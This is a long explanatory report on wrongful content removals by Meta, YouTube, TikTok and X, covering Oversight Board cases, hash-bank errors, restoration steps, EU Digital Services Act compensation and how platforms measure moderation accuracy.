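Undetected mistakes can also end up in training data. In 2021 the Board found that Meta had lost guidance allowing users to discuss the prison conditions of people Meta considers dangerous, such as the Kurdish militant leader Abdullah Öcalan. The Board asked Meta to check its automated systems and, where necessary, remove the resulting errors from its classifiers' training data. Meta restored the guidance but took no further action on the classifiers.

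### A permanently disabled account

The Board mostly reviews decisions about individual posts, although in 2021 it ruled on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. On 4 June 2026 it published its first ruling on a permanently disabled account, which was on Instagram and had more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board upheld the ban because the posts were credible threats of violence.

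Meta had been slow to act on the threats. The journalist had to complain to employees she knew, who got the account reviewed twice. The first review led Meta to remove a post that insulted her, and only the second identified the threats. SMEX (2026), a Lebanese digital-rights organisation, welcomed the ruling but argued that a system that requires contacts inside the company is discriminatory. People trying to undo a mistaken ban face the same problem, as the clinics that posted about abortion pills found.

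Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction stopped the user from broadcasting live but not from posting. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so there is almost no penalty between a ban on live video and losing the account. When the system wrongly accuses a user, the lack of a middle step makes the mistake much more harmful. The risk is greatest with violations so serious that users lose their account after just one, because they get no earlier warning that something has gone wrong.

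The Board asked for clearer rules after finding that two Meta pages give different thresholds for a 30-day restriction, five strikes and ten. It also wanted platforms to tell users what part automation played in a penalty, and to prioritise human review in borderline cases. Many people complained in their comments to the Board that a model had wrongly linked their accounts to child abuse. All of these changes would help someone in that position.

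But these are guiding principles for the whole industry. The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, and it expects to make them in later account cases. *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (Perez, 2026) reports that Meta welcomed the decision and promised initial responses after a review. Two months later, Meta's table of recommendations had no entry for the case, as expected given that the Board had made no formal recommendations.

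The case is also weak evidence about wrongful bans, because Meta chose it, referring an account that had threatened to shoot someone. Most of the 750 or more people who sent comments had quite different complaints. Users can't yet bring those complaints to the Board as appeals, because its charter and bylaws don't allow it. A newsroom that loses its account should therefore check whether Meta also removed a post that it can appeal. In the Somaliland case, Meta restored the whole page after the Board took up the appeal about the posts.

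### How many recommendations Meta carries out

The Board and Meta both publish a success rate of roughly three-quarters or more. The figures depend heavily on what counts as success.

| What counts | Share of recommendations | Whose count |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta did all of it | 19% of 317 | Board, August 2025 |
| Published evidence shows that Meta did all or part of it | 34% of 317 | Board, August 2025 |
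| Meta did it, is working on it or says it already does it | 74% of 317 | Board, August 2025 |
| Meta committed to doing it or to exploring whether it could | 80% of 326 | Meta, December 2025 |

The first two percentages are based on the Board's own count, which found that Meta had carried out 60 recommendations in full and 47 in part. Meta had reported progress on another 89. It said it had done, or was already doing, what 47 more called for, but published no evidence. It had declined 46 and omitted or reframed 26.

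The strict figures understate what Meta has done because some changes take years and others aren't publicly visible. But the Board says in its five-year review that Meta "has implemented 75%", and its own tally supports that figure only if unfinished work is included. Meta's 80% is looser still because it includes ideas that Meta is exploring and may reject.

Meta and the Board also classify individual recommendations differently. Meta's table marks the 2021 recommendation on human appeals against automated nudity removals as fully implemented, while the Board has recorded that Meta declined it.

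Meta calls a recommendation "complete" even when it has finished only the part it agreed to. For example, the Board asked for figures on restricted accounts and pages, with reasons, broken down by region and country. Meta considers this request complete because its EU transparency reports contain such data for EU member states, though they don't show how many pages it restricts in countries such as Ethiopia.

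One useful change is that Meta now lets people add context when they appeal the removal of a post. The option first covered hateful conduct and later all of Meta's content rules. In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals about hateful conduct, and 80% of the users who appealed added context. A newspaper that has quoted a slur can now explain why, though the figures don't show how often such explanations changed the outcome.

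### Whether the errors come back

After the breast cancer ruling, Meta removed other posts about breast cancer, as well as educational posts about ovulation and the vulva. In the OLF decision, the Board listed similar mistakes under the policy on dangerous organisations. Meta had removed a link to a Wikipedia article about the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a post mentioning the Somali group al-Shabaab, a post about the anti-colonial leader Amílcar Cabral, and the Hyderabad newspaper's report on the Taliban.

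This shows that the errors persist, but not that the rulings have failed. If a better classifier cut the wrongful removal of breast cancer posts from, say, 10,000 a year to 1,000, the Board could still find 15 of them every October. To know whether wrongful removals have fallen, someone would have to sample Meta's removals regularly, which the Board asked for in 2021.

Similar mistakes are also likely to recur, because a ruling applies to one post and perhaps to identical copies, and the next mistake usually involves different words. A reviewer who learns that the OLF is legal, for example, may still mistake another legal party for a banned group with a similar name.

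The Board seems to do better when a written rule is at fault. Meta told the Board that the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", led to more removals under its content rules than any other word. Meta had treated the word as praise whenever someone used it about a person on its banned list, although Arabic speakers often use it in other ways. Even a classifier that applied this rule perfectly would have kept removing legitimate news and commentary.

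The Board recommended a narrower rule in 2024, and Meta adopted most of its advice. The Board's data team later found that, among posts with more than 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. Events in the Middle East may account for some of the increase. Anyone can read the new rule and hold Meta to it, but users have no comparable way to check that a classifier has improved.

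### The case for and against the Board

The best argument for the Board is that it gets answers from Meta that nobody else does. The five-year review claims that no other entity has such access, and the record largely supports this. Without the Board's questions, the public wouldn't know that fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on the queue of Meta's possible mistakes, or that software could complete a review after the moderator had walked away. Appeals Centre Europe, the dispute body, decides far more cases but doesn't investigate how the mistakes happened.

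The Board depends on Meta's cooperation for information. Meta answered all of the Board's questions about a disabled Instagram account, a case Meta had referred to the Board. It answered none of the 14 questions about eating disorder posts, where its own reviewers had made the mistakes.

Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight", but a company's praise for the body that oversees it is weak evidence that the oversight is demanding. The Board acknowledges that none of Meta's competitors has followed the example, so someone whose video is removed from TikTok or YouTube can't appeal to it.

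Jan Penfrat of EDRi, the European digital-rights network, thinks that moderation on Meta's platforms has got worse since the Board began. In Dawn's *Facebook board admits 'frustrations' in oversight work* (2025), he argues that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster" and able to force systemic changes. Part of his complaint is that Meta now moderates too little, which is a separate problem from wrongful removal, but his point about size and speed applies equally to the removal of accurate posts. A press release restored after eight months is of little use, and most people who appealed in 2024 did not get their posts restored at all.

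No plausible budget would let the Board hear half a million appeals a year, though more staff would speed up its decisions. Giving it more power over Meta's systems would probably help more people. If the audit had been binding, for example, it could have corrected mistakes for users who had never heard of the Board. Meta is unlikely to grant that power voluntarily, and it has made large changes without waiting for advice. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme, and the Board could only say afterwards, in April, that the decision had been hasty.

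A more complicated objection is that the Board depends on Meta's money. The trust protects the Board from losing funds over a single ruling, but the Board needs a new commitment every few years, and it made budget cuts in 2024. There is no sign that this dependence has softened its language. It accused Meta of careless enforcement in the OLF case three months before announcing the latest funding. Any pressure would be harder to see in its choice of cases, because the public can read the 65 decisions from 2024 but not the hundreds of thousands of appeals that the Board passed over.

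## Restoring the material and undoing the damage

When the Oversight Board overturns a removal, Meta has to put the post back. That is usually the easiest repair, and it can leave much of the damage in place. The strike may still count against the account, a matching bank may remove the next copy, and readers may still believe a notice that called the article dangerous. A full repair would go roughly in this order:

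1. Restore the post.
2. Remove the strike, because until then one more mistake could cost the publisher its account.
3. Lift any limits on the account, such as a ban on live video or advertising.
4. Delete the item from every matching bank.
5. Restore identical copies that other people posted, and clear their strikes and limits too.
6. Correct the notices sent to people who shared the item.
7. Look for different items that the same fault removed.

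The order of these steps is a practical inference, but some of them are hard to move. Some banks scan existing posts as well as new uploads, so a platform that restores the copies before deleting the bank entry may remove them all again. Limits also expire while the appeal is pending. Someone who wins an appeal 31 days into a 30-day ban on live video has already served the whole penalty, and the platform can only clear the strike.

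### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

The error began when a human reviewer put the cartoon into a matching bank for criminal organisations. Meta converts each banked picture into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and its software removed posts whose pictures matched. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before a picture entered this kind of bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed.

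The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement. But of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (98%) won. The cartoon stayed in the bank of images that Meta's software was set to remove, so reviewers kept having to restore individual copies.

The removals and successful appeals triggered an automated alert to a Meta engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's post. Meta still hadn't reviewed the entry when the Board raised the case a month later. It then restored the remaining copies and reversed the strikes and limits that came with the removals. Meta told the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure.

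According to Meta's *Restored content* page, last updated three weeks after the ruling, one appeal is enough to restore all copies of the same content when the company has wrongly removed many of them. However, 210 successful appeals did not restore every copy of the cartoon.

### A trigger that would have caught it

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. A safer design stops using the entry first and asks for a review afterwards. Suppose that a platform pauses any entry once four of the first five appeals against it succeed, and that reviewers mistakenly grant 10% of appeals against sound entries. A sound entry would then trip the rule about once in 2,200 times. An entry with the cartoon's 98% success rate would trip it more than 99% of the time, after five appeals at most. (The rule and the 10% are invented.)

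Meta described something similar in its reply to the Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. Some of its teams had an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an item after a few successful appeals if a large enough share of appeals succeed. Meta expected more teams to adopt it. When reviewers clear an item, they move it to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal.

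This kind of trigger depends on people appealing and on reviewers judging the item afresh. Meta's banks can also give guidance to reviewers, who may defer to an entry they should question. If an LLM reviews the appeals and misreads the picture the same way as the person who banked it, the appeals will fail and the trigger will never fire.

Meta has since added a safeguard that doesn't need appeals, which it describes in its report on the second half of 2025. When an entry produces an unusually high number of matches, the system pauses enforcement so that someone can review the entry. If nobody reviews it by the deadline, the pause becomes permanent. This fixes what went wrong in Colombia, because an ignored alert now leaves the picture up. The safeguard won't catch a mistaken entry that matches only a few posts a week. A terrorist video that thousands of people upload at once could also trigger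 the pause, and Meta would then have to review it quickly or let it spread.

The deadline isn't public because Meta shared the document with the Board in confidence. Meta also refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for one component could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier step's mistake. That argument is fair for some errors, but with the cartoon, the later step found the mistake 210 times and the bank didn't change.

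Deleting an entry from Meta's own bank may not be enough either, because Meta also takes part in a shared hash database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group. CDT (2022) commented on the case that it was unclear whether Meta keeps the two collections separate. The cartoon probably did not belong in the shared database, but a news photograph of a real attack might well end up there, so its publisher should ask about both collections.

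### The Guardian Australia photograph

In 2020 a Facebook user posted a photograph from the 1890s of Aboriginal men in chains. Facebook's automated nudity filter removed it, although no genitals were visible, and the company restricted the user's account. Facebook restored the post and apologised the day after Guardian Australia asked about the decision (Techdirt, 2020).

Guardian Australia's report on the mistake included the same photograph, which Facebook had just admitted was allowed. Facebook still blocked posts that linked to the report and gave 30-day suspensions to some of the people who tried to share it. Fox News reported that dozens of users had trouble sharing it. Facebook had evidently corrected one decision without changing the filter. Putting the photograph in an "ignore" bank would probably have protected the later posts, even if retraining the filter took months.

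Finding everything a faulty classifier has removed is harder than finding what a bad bank entry removed, because the bank entry leaves a list of matches. The platform has to correct the classifier, rerun it on past removals, restore the items that now score very low and send the doubtful ones to a reviewer. This works only while the platform still has the removed posts.

Waiting for appeals would miss most wrongful removals. Techdirt reported 39.5 million removals for nudity or sexual activity in the first quarter of 2020 and 2.5 million appeals, or about 6%. Most of the removals were presumably correct, which explains much of the low appeal rate, but some people with a good case will have given up too. A platform can restore posts in bulk when it knows what caused the wrongful removals, as Facebook did after its link-filter bug in March 2020.

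### The people who shared it

In its false warnings about the Kansas Reflector, Facebook also accused the people who had shared the site's stories. According to The Handbasket's *A local news site was critical of Facebook*, one notice began "It looks like you tried to gather sensitive" information, which describes phishing.

Meta declined to send these readers a correction, and it apologized in a post on X that many of them will never have seen. Readers told the Kansas Reflector that some links were still missing after Meta announced that it had reversed the error, and Facebook didn't answer the newsroom's reports. The Marion County Record notes that the Reflector's staff were dealing with this while trying to cover the end of the state's legislative session.

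A correction should be easy to send, since the platform knows who received the false notice. If the platform won't send one, the publisher can post its own and quote the platform's admission, though this will mostly reach readers who still trust the site enough to visit it.

### What a late restoration is worth

News loses its audience quickly. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer, 2025) tracked the hourly views of about 48,000 videos from 75 countries and found that a video took about seven hours, on average, to get half of its first-day views. The study covered only the first 24 hours, so reaching half of a video's lifetime views would take longer. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) found that Facebook posts by US news publishers got 90% of their likes, shares and comments within 30 hours.

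Goldstein and colleagues found that removals did not contain harmful posts very well. In normal times, the median removed post had been up for 21 hours, and removal prevented only about 21% of the engagement they predicted the posts would otherwise get. (They couldn't separate Facebook's removals from publishers' own deletions.) For a wrongly removed report, the post's age at removal matters as much as how long it stays down. A report removed a day after publication may lose a fifth of its audience even if it is never restored, but one blocked at upload loses nearly all of its audience if the appeal takes 30 hours. Platforms could therefore reduce the damage by handling appeals about new posts first.

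Health information varies more in how long it keeps finding readers. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026) compared TikTok videos that stir up fear about food with other food videos. Half of the comments arrived within about a day for ordinary videos and within 1.8 days for the frightening ones. On one video, in which a clinician called a brand of snack "literally garbage", half of the comments came more than 234 days later. Comments are only a rough guide to views, but a general guide to symptoms could plausibly still find readers after a month offline. A warning about a contaminated batch of food would be too late by then, and people who missed it may have eaten the food. A correction that is removed for two days is also unavailable during much of the discussion of the false alarm.

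It is an open question whether restored posts regain their reach. The closest evidence measures how much restored accounts post, not how many people see their posts. In *I'll be back*, Kapoor, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that of 56,927 Twitter accounts under suspension on 29 June 2019, 1,626 were active again on 8 October. Among those with tweets in both halves of the year, tweets per account fell by 54% in the second half, which the researchers interpreted as less spammy behaviour.

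That figure includes time when the accounts couldn't tweet. The second half began on 29 June, when all of them were still suspended, and some may have stayed suspended until early October. An account that was suspended until then and resumed tweeting at its old rate would show a drop of about 55%. The sample also mixes mistaken suspensions with deserved ones that ended. So the study can't show that suspension discourages people from posting, let alone that it reduces their readership.

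Restored accounts can be less visible than before, as Bisan Owda's was when TikTok made many of her posts ineligible for recommendation. A publisher whose report is no longer timely will probably do better to post it again than to rely on the restored original. It should first get the platform to confirm that the item has been removed from its matching banks.

### Compensation

Article 54 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, gives users the right to seek compensation for "any damage or loss suffered due to an infringement" of a platform's obligations under the act. A platform that removes an accurate article by mistake may not have infringed the act if it explains the removal and handles the complaint properly. A newsroom has a better claim if the platform sent no statement of reasons or let software decide the complaint alone.

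The user then has to prove that the loss wouldn't have happened if the platform had complied, and has to put a figure on it, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It is still unclear whether harm to reputation counts, which would be the main loss for a newspaper whose readers were told that its site was unsafe. Lost advertising may come to very little. If a report loses 20,000 visits and each thousand visits earns €10, the newsroom is out €200. (These numbers are invented.)

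In autumn 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with over 20,000 followers on X, criticised a proposed EU law on detecting child abuse material. X's automated systems linked his post to child sexual exploitation and dropped his account from search suggestions without telling him. He got no clear answer until January 2024, when X's lawyers confirmed the restriction and said X had lifted it. In July the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken its contract and its duty to give reasons, and awarded him $1.87. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) says this is, as far as he knows, the first damages award under the DSA.

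The $1.87 was a partial refund of Mekić's X Premium subscription, so the case doesn't establish that someone with a free account could recover anything. It is more useful as a model of procedure. Mekić represented himself under the European Small Claims Procedure, which covers claims of up to €5,000. X argued that his other demands would cost it far more than that, but the court disagreed.

A Belgian court awarded much more, €27,279, to Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, because Meta had wrongly restricted the visibility of his posts without telling him. Leerssen explains that the award rests on the rules about automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Those rules protect individuals, so a freelance journalist might be able to use them where a newspaper company couldn't.

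### What platforms disclose about delay

Platforms publish far more about how many items they restore than about how long it takes. Meta reports the number of items restored, including posts that stayed up behind a warning screen it later lifted. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) also highlights a count, of almost 50 million reversals. These totals count a post restored after ten minutes the same as one restored after six months.

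The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the median time they take to decide complaints. That time is measured from when the user complains, and the median includes rejected complaints. If someone discovers a removal after 20 days, complains and wins the next day, the case counts as one day, although the post was down for three weeks.

Researchers can study delays before removal more easily than delays before restoration. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) compared the age of posts when platforms acted on them in 2024. Facebook consistently took some actions about a month after publication, while the delay for X was exactly zero, probably because of how X fills in its dates rather than how fast it works. A similar measure for restorations would need the dates when each item was removed and restored. Platforms should also publish the time taken by the slowest tenth of restorations,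 because if nine posts in ten return within an hour and the rest take a month, the median is still under an hour.

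## Measuring how often credible material is wrongly removed

No large platform is known to publish how often it wrongly removes news reports or health information. The error rates that platforms do publish cover all removals together. Some of these rates come from successful appeals and others from re-checking a sample of decisions, so they are hard to compare. Outside auditors could help, but they seldom see the removed posts.

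### Successful appeals

In February 2026 the European Commission reported that users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. The 30% can't be read as the error rate for all removals, because it leaves out decisions that nobody contested, and people are more likely to complain when they have a good case.

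Facebook's rate of wrongful removal looks very different depending on whether restored items are measured against complaints or against all removals. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and other unpaid items in the EU in the first half of 2025. It received about 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,000 items, which is 35% of complaints but only 3.3% of removals. The share of removals that were wrong is probably higher than 3.3%, because some people with a good case never complained, but these counts don't show how much higher.

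Meta breaks the counts down by rule. The percentages below are calculated from them.

| Rule | Removals | Complaints | Complaints that succeeded | Restorations as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,000 | 396,000 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,000 | 86,000 | 41% | 6.9% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1,613,000 | 215,000 | 39% | 5.2% |
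| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,000 | 20,000 | 27% | 3.7% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 197,000 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,000 | 41,000 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 10,944,000 | 389,000 | 27% | 1.0% |

The first three rules catch cancer awareness posts, reports on armed groups and information about medicines more often than the other rules do. Complaints under these rules succeed fairly often, though most of them are probably about other material.

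The cybersecurity row is the hardest to interpret. Facebook told some readers of the Kansas Reflector that its articles posed a cybersecurity risk. Under the cybersecurity rule, 94% of complaints succeeded, but users contested only about one removal in 38. The counts don't show whether nearly all the uncontested removals were of real phishing links, whose owners had no reason to complain, or whether many people whose harmless link was removed didn't think it worth the trouble.

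Complaint figures also depend on how a platform treats people who complain. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a compilation of platforms' own filings, reports that in the second half of 2025 TikTok reversed 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints and YouTube reversed 9.6% of 7 million. YouTube also recorded about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints. Its low reversal rate could mean it makes fewer mistakes, receives more baseless complaints, or rejects valid ones more often.

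Changes over time are sometimes more informative. In late 2024 Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, reasonably infers that Meta was taking down more posts that broke no rules. But the appeals can't show what share of the 66.6 million was wrong, because some groups of users are much more willing to appeal than others.

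### A minimum number of mistakes

Appeals can set a minimum for the error rate, though they can't give the rate itself. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a paper by three Meta authors published in November, sets out the argument. Suppose a platform removes D posts and later reverses R of those removals on appeal. Each reversal is an admission by the platform that it misapplied its rules, so at least R of the D removals were wrongful. This minimum holds no matter who appeals, though R will be far below the true number of mistakes if only the angriest users do.

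A platform could declare an error budget, the largest share of its removals that it will accept being wrong. In the paper's example, a platform with a 3% budget removes 1,000,000 posts, so it is allowed 30,000 mistakes. It reverses 47,000 of those removals, which amounts to admitting 47,000 mistakes, so anyone can tell that it missed its target without examining the posts.

The platform might answer that some of its reversals were themselves mistakes. If a share *e* of them were, then (1 − *e*) × 47,000 were genuine. This falls to 30,000 when *e* is 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%, so the platform has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of its reversals were unjustified. The breach would be apparent once about 64% of the eventual reversals had come in.

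The argument holds only under certain conditions:

- Every reversal in the count concerns one of the D removals. A count of all reversals made in the same six months won't do, because some of them undo earlier removals.
- The platform counts each removal once, however many times it reviewed it.
- The second reviewer applied the same rules to the same evidence. Restorations made out of goodwill, after a change of rule or because of new evidence don't count.
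- The platform set its target in advance, for this set of removals, and didn't derive it from appeals.

The condition about evidence is strict for publishers, who often win appeals by supplying context that the first reviewer never saw. A reversal won that way wouldn't count towards the minimum, even though the report should have stayed up. R may therefore leave out many of the most important mistakes in moderating news.

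A low R doesn't show that a platform rarely removes posts wrongly. If a platform wrongly removes 100,000 posts and only 1% of those users appeal, it can reverse at most 1,000 of those removals on appeal. It can also lower R by rejecting valid appeals. And if users can appeal only 2% of removals, R can never exceed a 3% budget, however many removals are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to label such a result "uninformative" so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

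Their paper also warns against relying on a comparison between R and the platform's own audit. Suppose an audit concludes that the platform made at most 50,000 mistakes, using a method whose upper limit is too low only 2.5% of the time. If R exceeds 50,000, the true number of mistakes must too, so the audit's limit was too low. This can happen at most 2.5% of the time unless something is wrong with the audit or the counts. If moderation gets worse and the audit correctly measures the decline, the limit rises as well and the comparison gives no warning.

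The paper is theoretical and contains no results from any platform. EU law also doesn't require platforms to declare a target, so outsiders usually have nothing to compare R with. But the necessary counts are large enough to be useful. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide that quarter and reinstated 8.4 million, a ratio of 4.8%. If TikTok had promised that no more than 3% of its removals would be wrong, it would have had to explain the higher figure. It might have answered that some of the reinstated videos were removed in an earlier quarter, which only TikTok could check.

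### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's experience early in the pandemic is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a platform relies more on software. In March 2020 the company sent many reviewers home and let its systems remove more videos without a human check. Its published data for the quarters before and after are approximately as follows.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
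|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals almost doubled and reinstatements nearly quadrupled, so the minimum share of removals that were mistakes doubled, from 0.7% to 1.4%. The true share was probably much higher in both quarters, since users appealed fewer than 3% of removals.

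YouTube had expected this. For the most dangerous subjects, such as violent extremism and child safety, it chose to remove too much rather than leave harmful videos up. It also put more staff on appeals, which may have raised the success rate, and generally issued no strikes for removals that nobody had reviewed, which gave users less reason to appeal. People also uploaded different videos during lockdowns. But these changes seem unlikely to explain the whole increase, so the data are fairly good evidence that removing human checks caused more mistakes. The data cover YouTube's 2020 classifiers and don't separate out news or health videos.

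### Re-checking a random sample

A platform can avoid relying on appeals by having experienced reviewers re-examine a random sample of removals. The share of removals they agree with is an estimate of precision. The main advantage of this method is that it includes cases where people gave up without appealing.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced the company's figure for "enforcement precision". Meta said that about one removal in ten was a mistake, and that it had wrongly removed less than one in every 1,000 items posted. Both can be true, but the second figure measures the risk to an average post, and most posts are things like holiday photographs that no classifier would flag. By the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

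Re-checking also misses some wrongful removals, because the second reviewers use the same rules and often the same training as the system they are checking. If the guidance wrongly treats a neutral report about the Taliban as praise, the software will remove the report, the auditor will agree, and the removal will count as correct. This also keeps R low, since the people who decide appeals follow the same guidance.

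Meta's precision figure also covers only removals. In the first half of 2025, Facebook demoted almost 9 million items in the EU because fact-checkers had rated them as misinformation, and some of these may well have been about health. Users complained about 208,000 of the demotions and won 4.5% of the time, a far lower rate than for removals. The fact-checkers may have been right more often than Facebook's classifiers, or Facebook may have been reluctant to overrule the fact-checkers.

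### What EU reports call "accuracy"

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how they use automation in moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. In templates the Commission adopted in 2024, platforms report accuracy, precision and recall, and how they measured them. Recall is the share of violating content that the system catches. The first reports to use these templates cover the second half of 2025.

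Neither the act nor the templates specify what data platforms must use to calculate accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could use a random sample, describe its accuracy only in words, or count every decision that nobody overturned as accurate. The last method takes almost no effort, but it would let a platform raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more complaints.

TikTok has changed how it reports the accuracy of its automated moderation. TikTok (2023) wrote that the relevant measure was the outcome of user appeals. In August 2025 it announced an accuracy rate of 99.2% without defining it. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of automated decisions in the second half of 2025 had been "confirmed as correct". The two figures may well measure different things, so the lower one does not necessarily mean that accuracy declined.

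The table gives recent figures for TikTok, Meta and YouTube, with the definition each company used. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026).

| Platform | Where and when | Figure | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | Worldwide, first half of 2026 | Precision about 91% and 92% | Correct removals out of all removals |
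| Facebook, Instagram | EU, second half of 2025 | Precision 96% and 97%, recall 52% and 73% | EU template's terms, for automated moderation |
| Facebook and Instagram combined | EU, first half of 2025 | "Automation overturn rate" 4.1% | Share of automated actions that Meta later undid |
| TikTok | EU, second half of 2025 | Precision 97.6%, recall 93.8% | Automated decisions "confirmed as correct" (precision) |
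| YouTube, excluding advertisements | EU, second half of 2025 | Precision 86%, recall 0.15% | EU template's terms, for automated moderation |

Meta's worldwide precision is lower than its European precision, possibly because the worldwide figure includes human decisions. Meta calls the overturn rate only "directionally approximate", since some content is restored for reasons other than error and some errors are never reversed.

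The platforms also report "accuracy", which is almost useless by itself. YouTube's was 98.9%. If accuracy means the share of all items that the system classified correctly, YouTube's three figures are consistent with each other when about 1.1% of items broke the rules and the system missed nearly all of them. A system that never removed anything would also have scored 98.9%. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although Facebook reports that its software missed 48% of violating content.

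TikTok's and Facebook's recall figures can't safely be compared either. TikTok's recall figure, 93.8%, is the same as the share of violating content that it publicly said its software had handled without human review. If TikTok used that share as its recall, it left out every violating video that nobody found, and the figure can't be compared with Facebook's 52%.

YouTube has the lowest precision in the table, even though it reversed a much smaller share of complaints than TikTok. It reported about 30 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its rules. If 14% of those were wrong, it made about 4 million mistakes, but it reversed fewer than 700,000 decisions after complaints. The comparison is rough because the precision figure covers only automated decisions and some of the complaints may have been about advertisements. Still, it suggests that appeals corrected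 at most about one mistake in six.

Even software with high precision makes many mistakes when it removes tens of millions of uploads. TikTok's EU report for the first half of 2026 lists about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them automated, according to Social Media Today. If precision stayed at 97.6%, TikTok's software wrongly removed over 2 million uploads in six months.

### How a good average can hide bad treatment of news

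Suppose that a platform removes a million posts and that 1% of them are news reports. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Removed | Correctly | Wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 973,000 | 17,000 | 98.3% |
| All removals | 1,000,000 | 980,000 | 20,000 | 98% |

The platform can truthfully report 98% precision even though nearly a third of its news removals are mistakes. It also has little incentive to fix them, because eliminating them all would raise its overall precision by only 0.3 percentage points.

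The platform has to sample news separately, because even a larger overall audit might include too few news reports to reveal the problem. A random sample of 1,000 removals would include about ten news reports, enough to estimate the precision of news removals only to within about 28 percentage points either way. With 400 news reports, the margin would shrink to about 4.5 points.

Meta's figures by language suggest that its headline overturn rate can mislead. In the first half of 2025, the overturn rate for automated removals of ordinary Facebook content ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The headline rate was 4.1%, lower than the rate in any of the 24 languages, because it also covers Instagram and other kinds of automated action, which must have had lower rates. An Italian newsroom that relied on the headline rate would have badly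 underestimated how often Facebook undid its automated removals of Italian posts. But it couldn't conclude that Facebook made four times as many mistakes in Italian as in Slovenian, because Italians may complain more.

A useful report would give precision separately by source type, language and rule. No large platform is known to publish all three breakdowns.

- **Source type:** The EU rules don't ask for it. Under the European Media Freedom Act, platforms must count restrictions on media outlets that have made a declaration, but not how many of them were mistakes.
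- **Language:** Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages in their reports for the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found. X covered seven. TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which in Belgium, for instance, mixes Dutch with French.
- **Rule:** Meta publishes removals, complaints and restorations by rule, from which the first table in this section derives, but these are counts of appeals, not precision.

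Publishing separate breakdowns by type of source (news, health and everything else), by language (24) and by rule (the 14 that Meta lists) would require at most 41 samples. At 400 reviews each, that is 16,400 reviews, or fewer if one sampled post counts towards all three breakdowns. This is a small number for a company that removes tens of millions of posts in the EU every six months. Platforms could object that measuring every combination of source, language and rule would take too many reviews, since the 1,008 combinations would need about 400,000. Some groups, such as health posts in Maltese, would probably still be too small to measure well.

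### Outside audits

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet the act's obligations. Auditors can be strict. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2026 for the second year in a row. But a platform could satisfy the duty to publish an accuracy indicator without any outsider checking whether it was right to remove a particular set of news reports.

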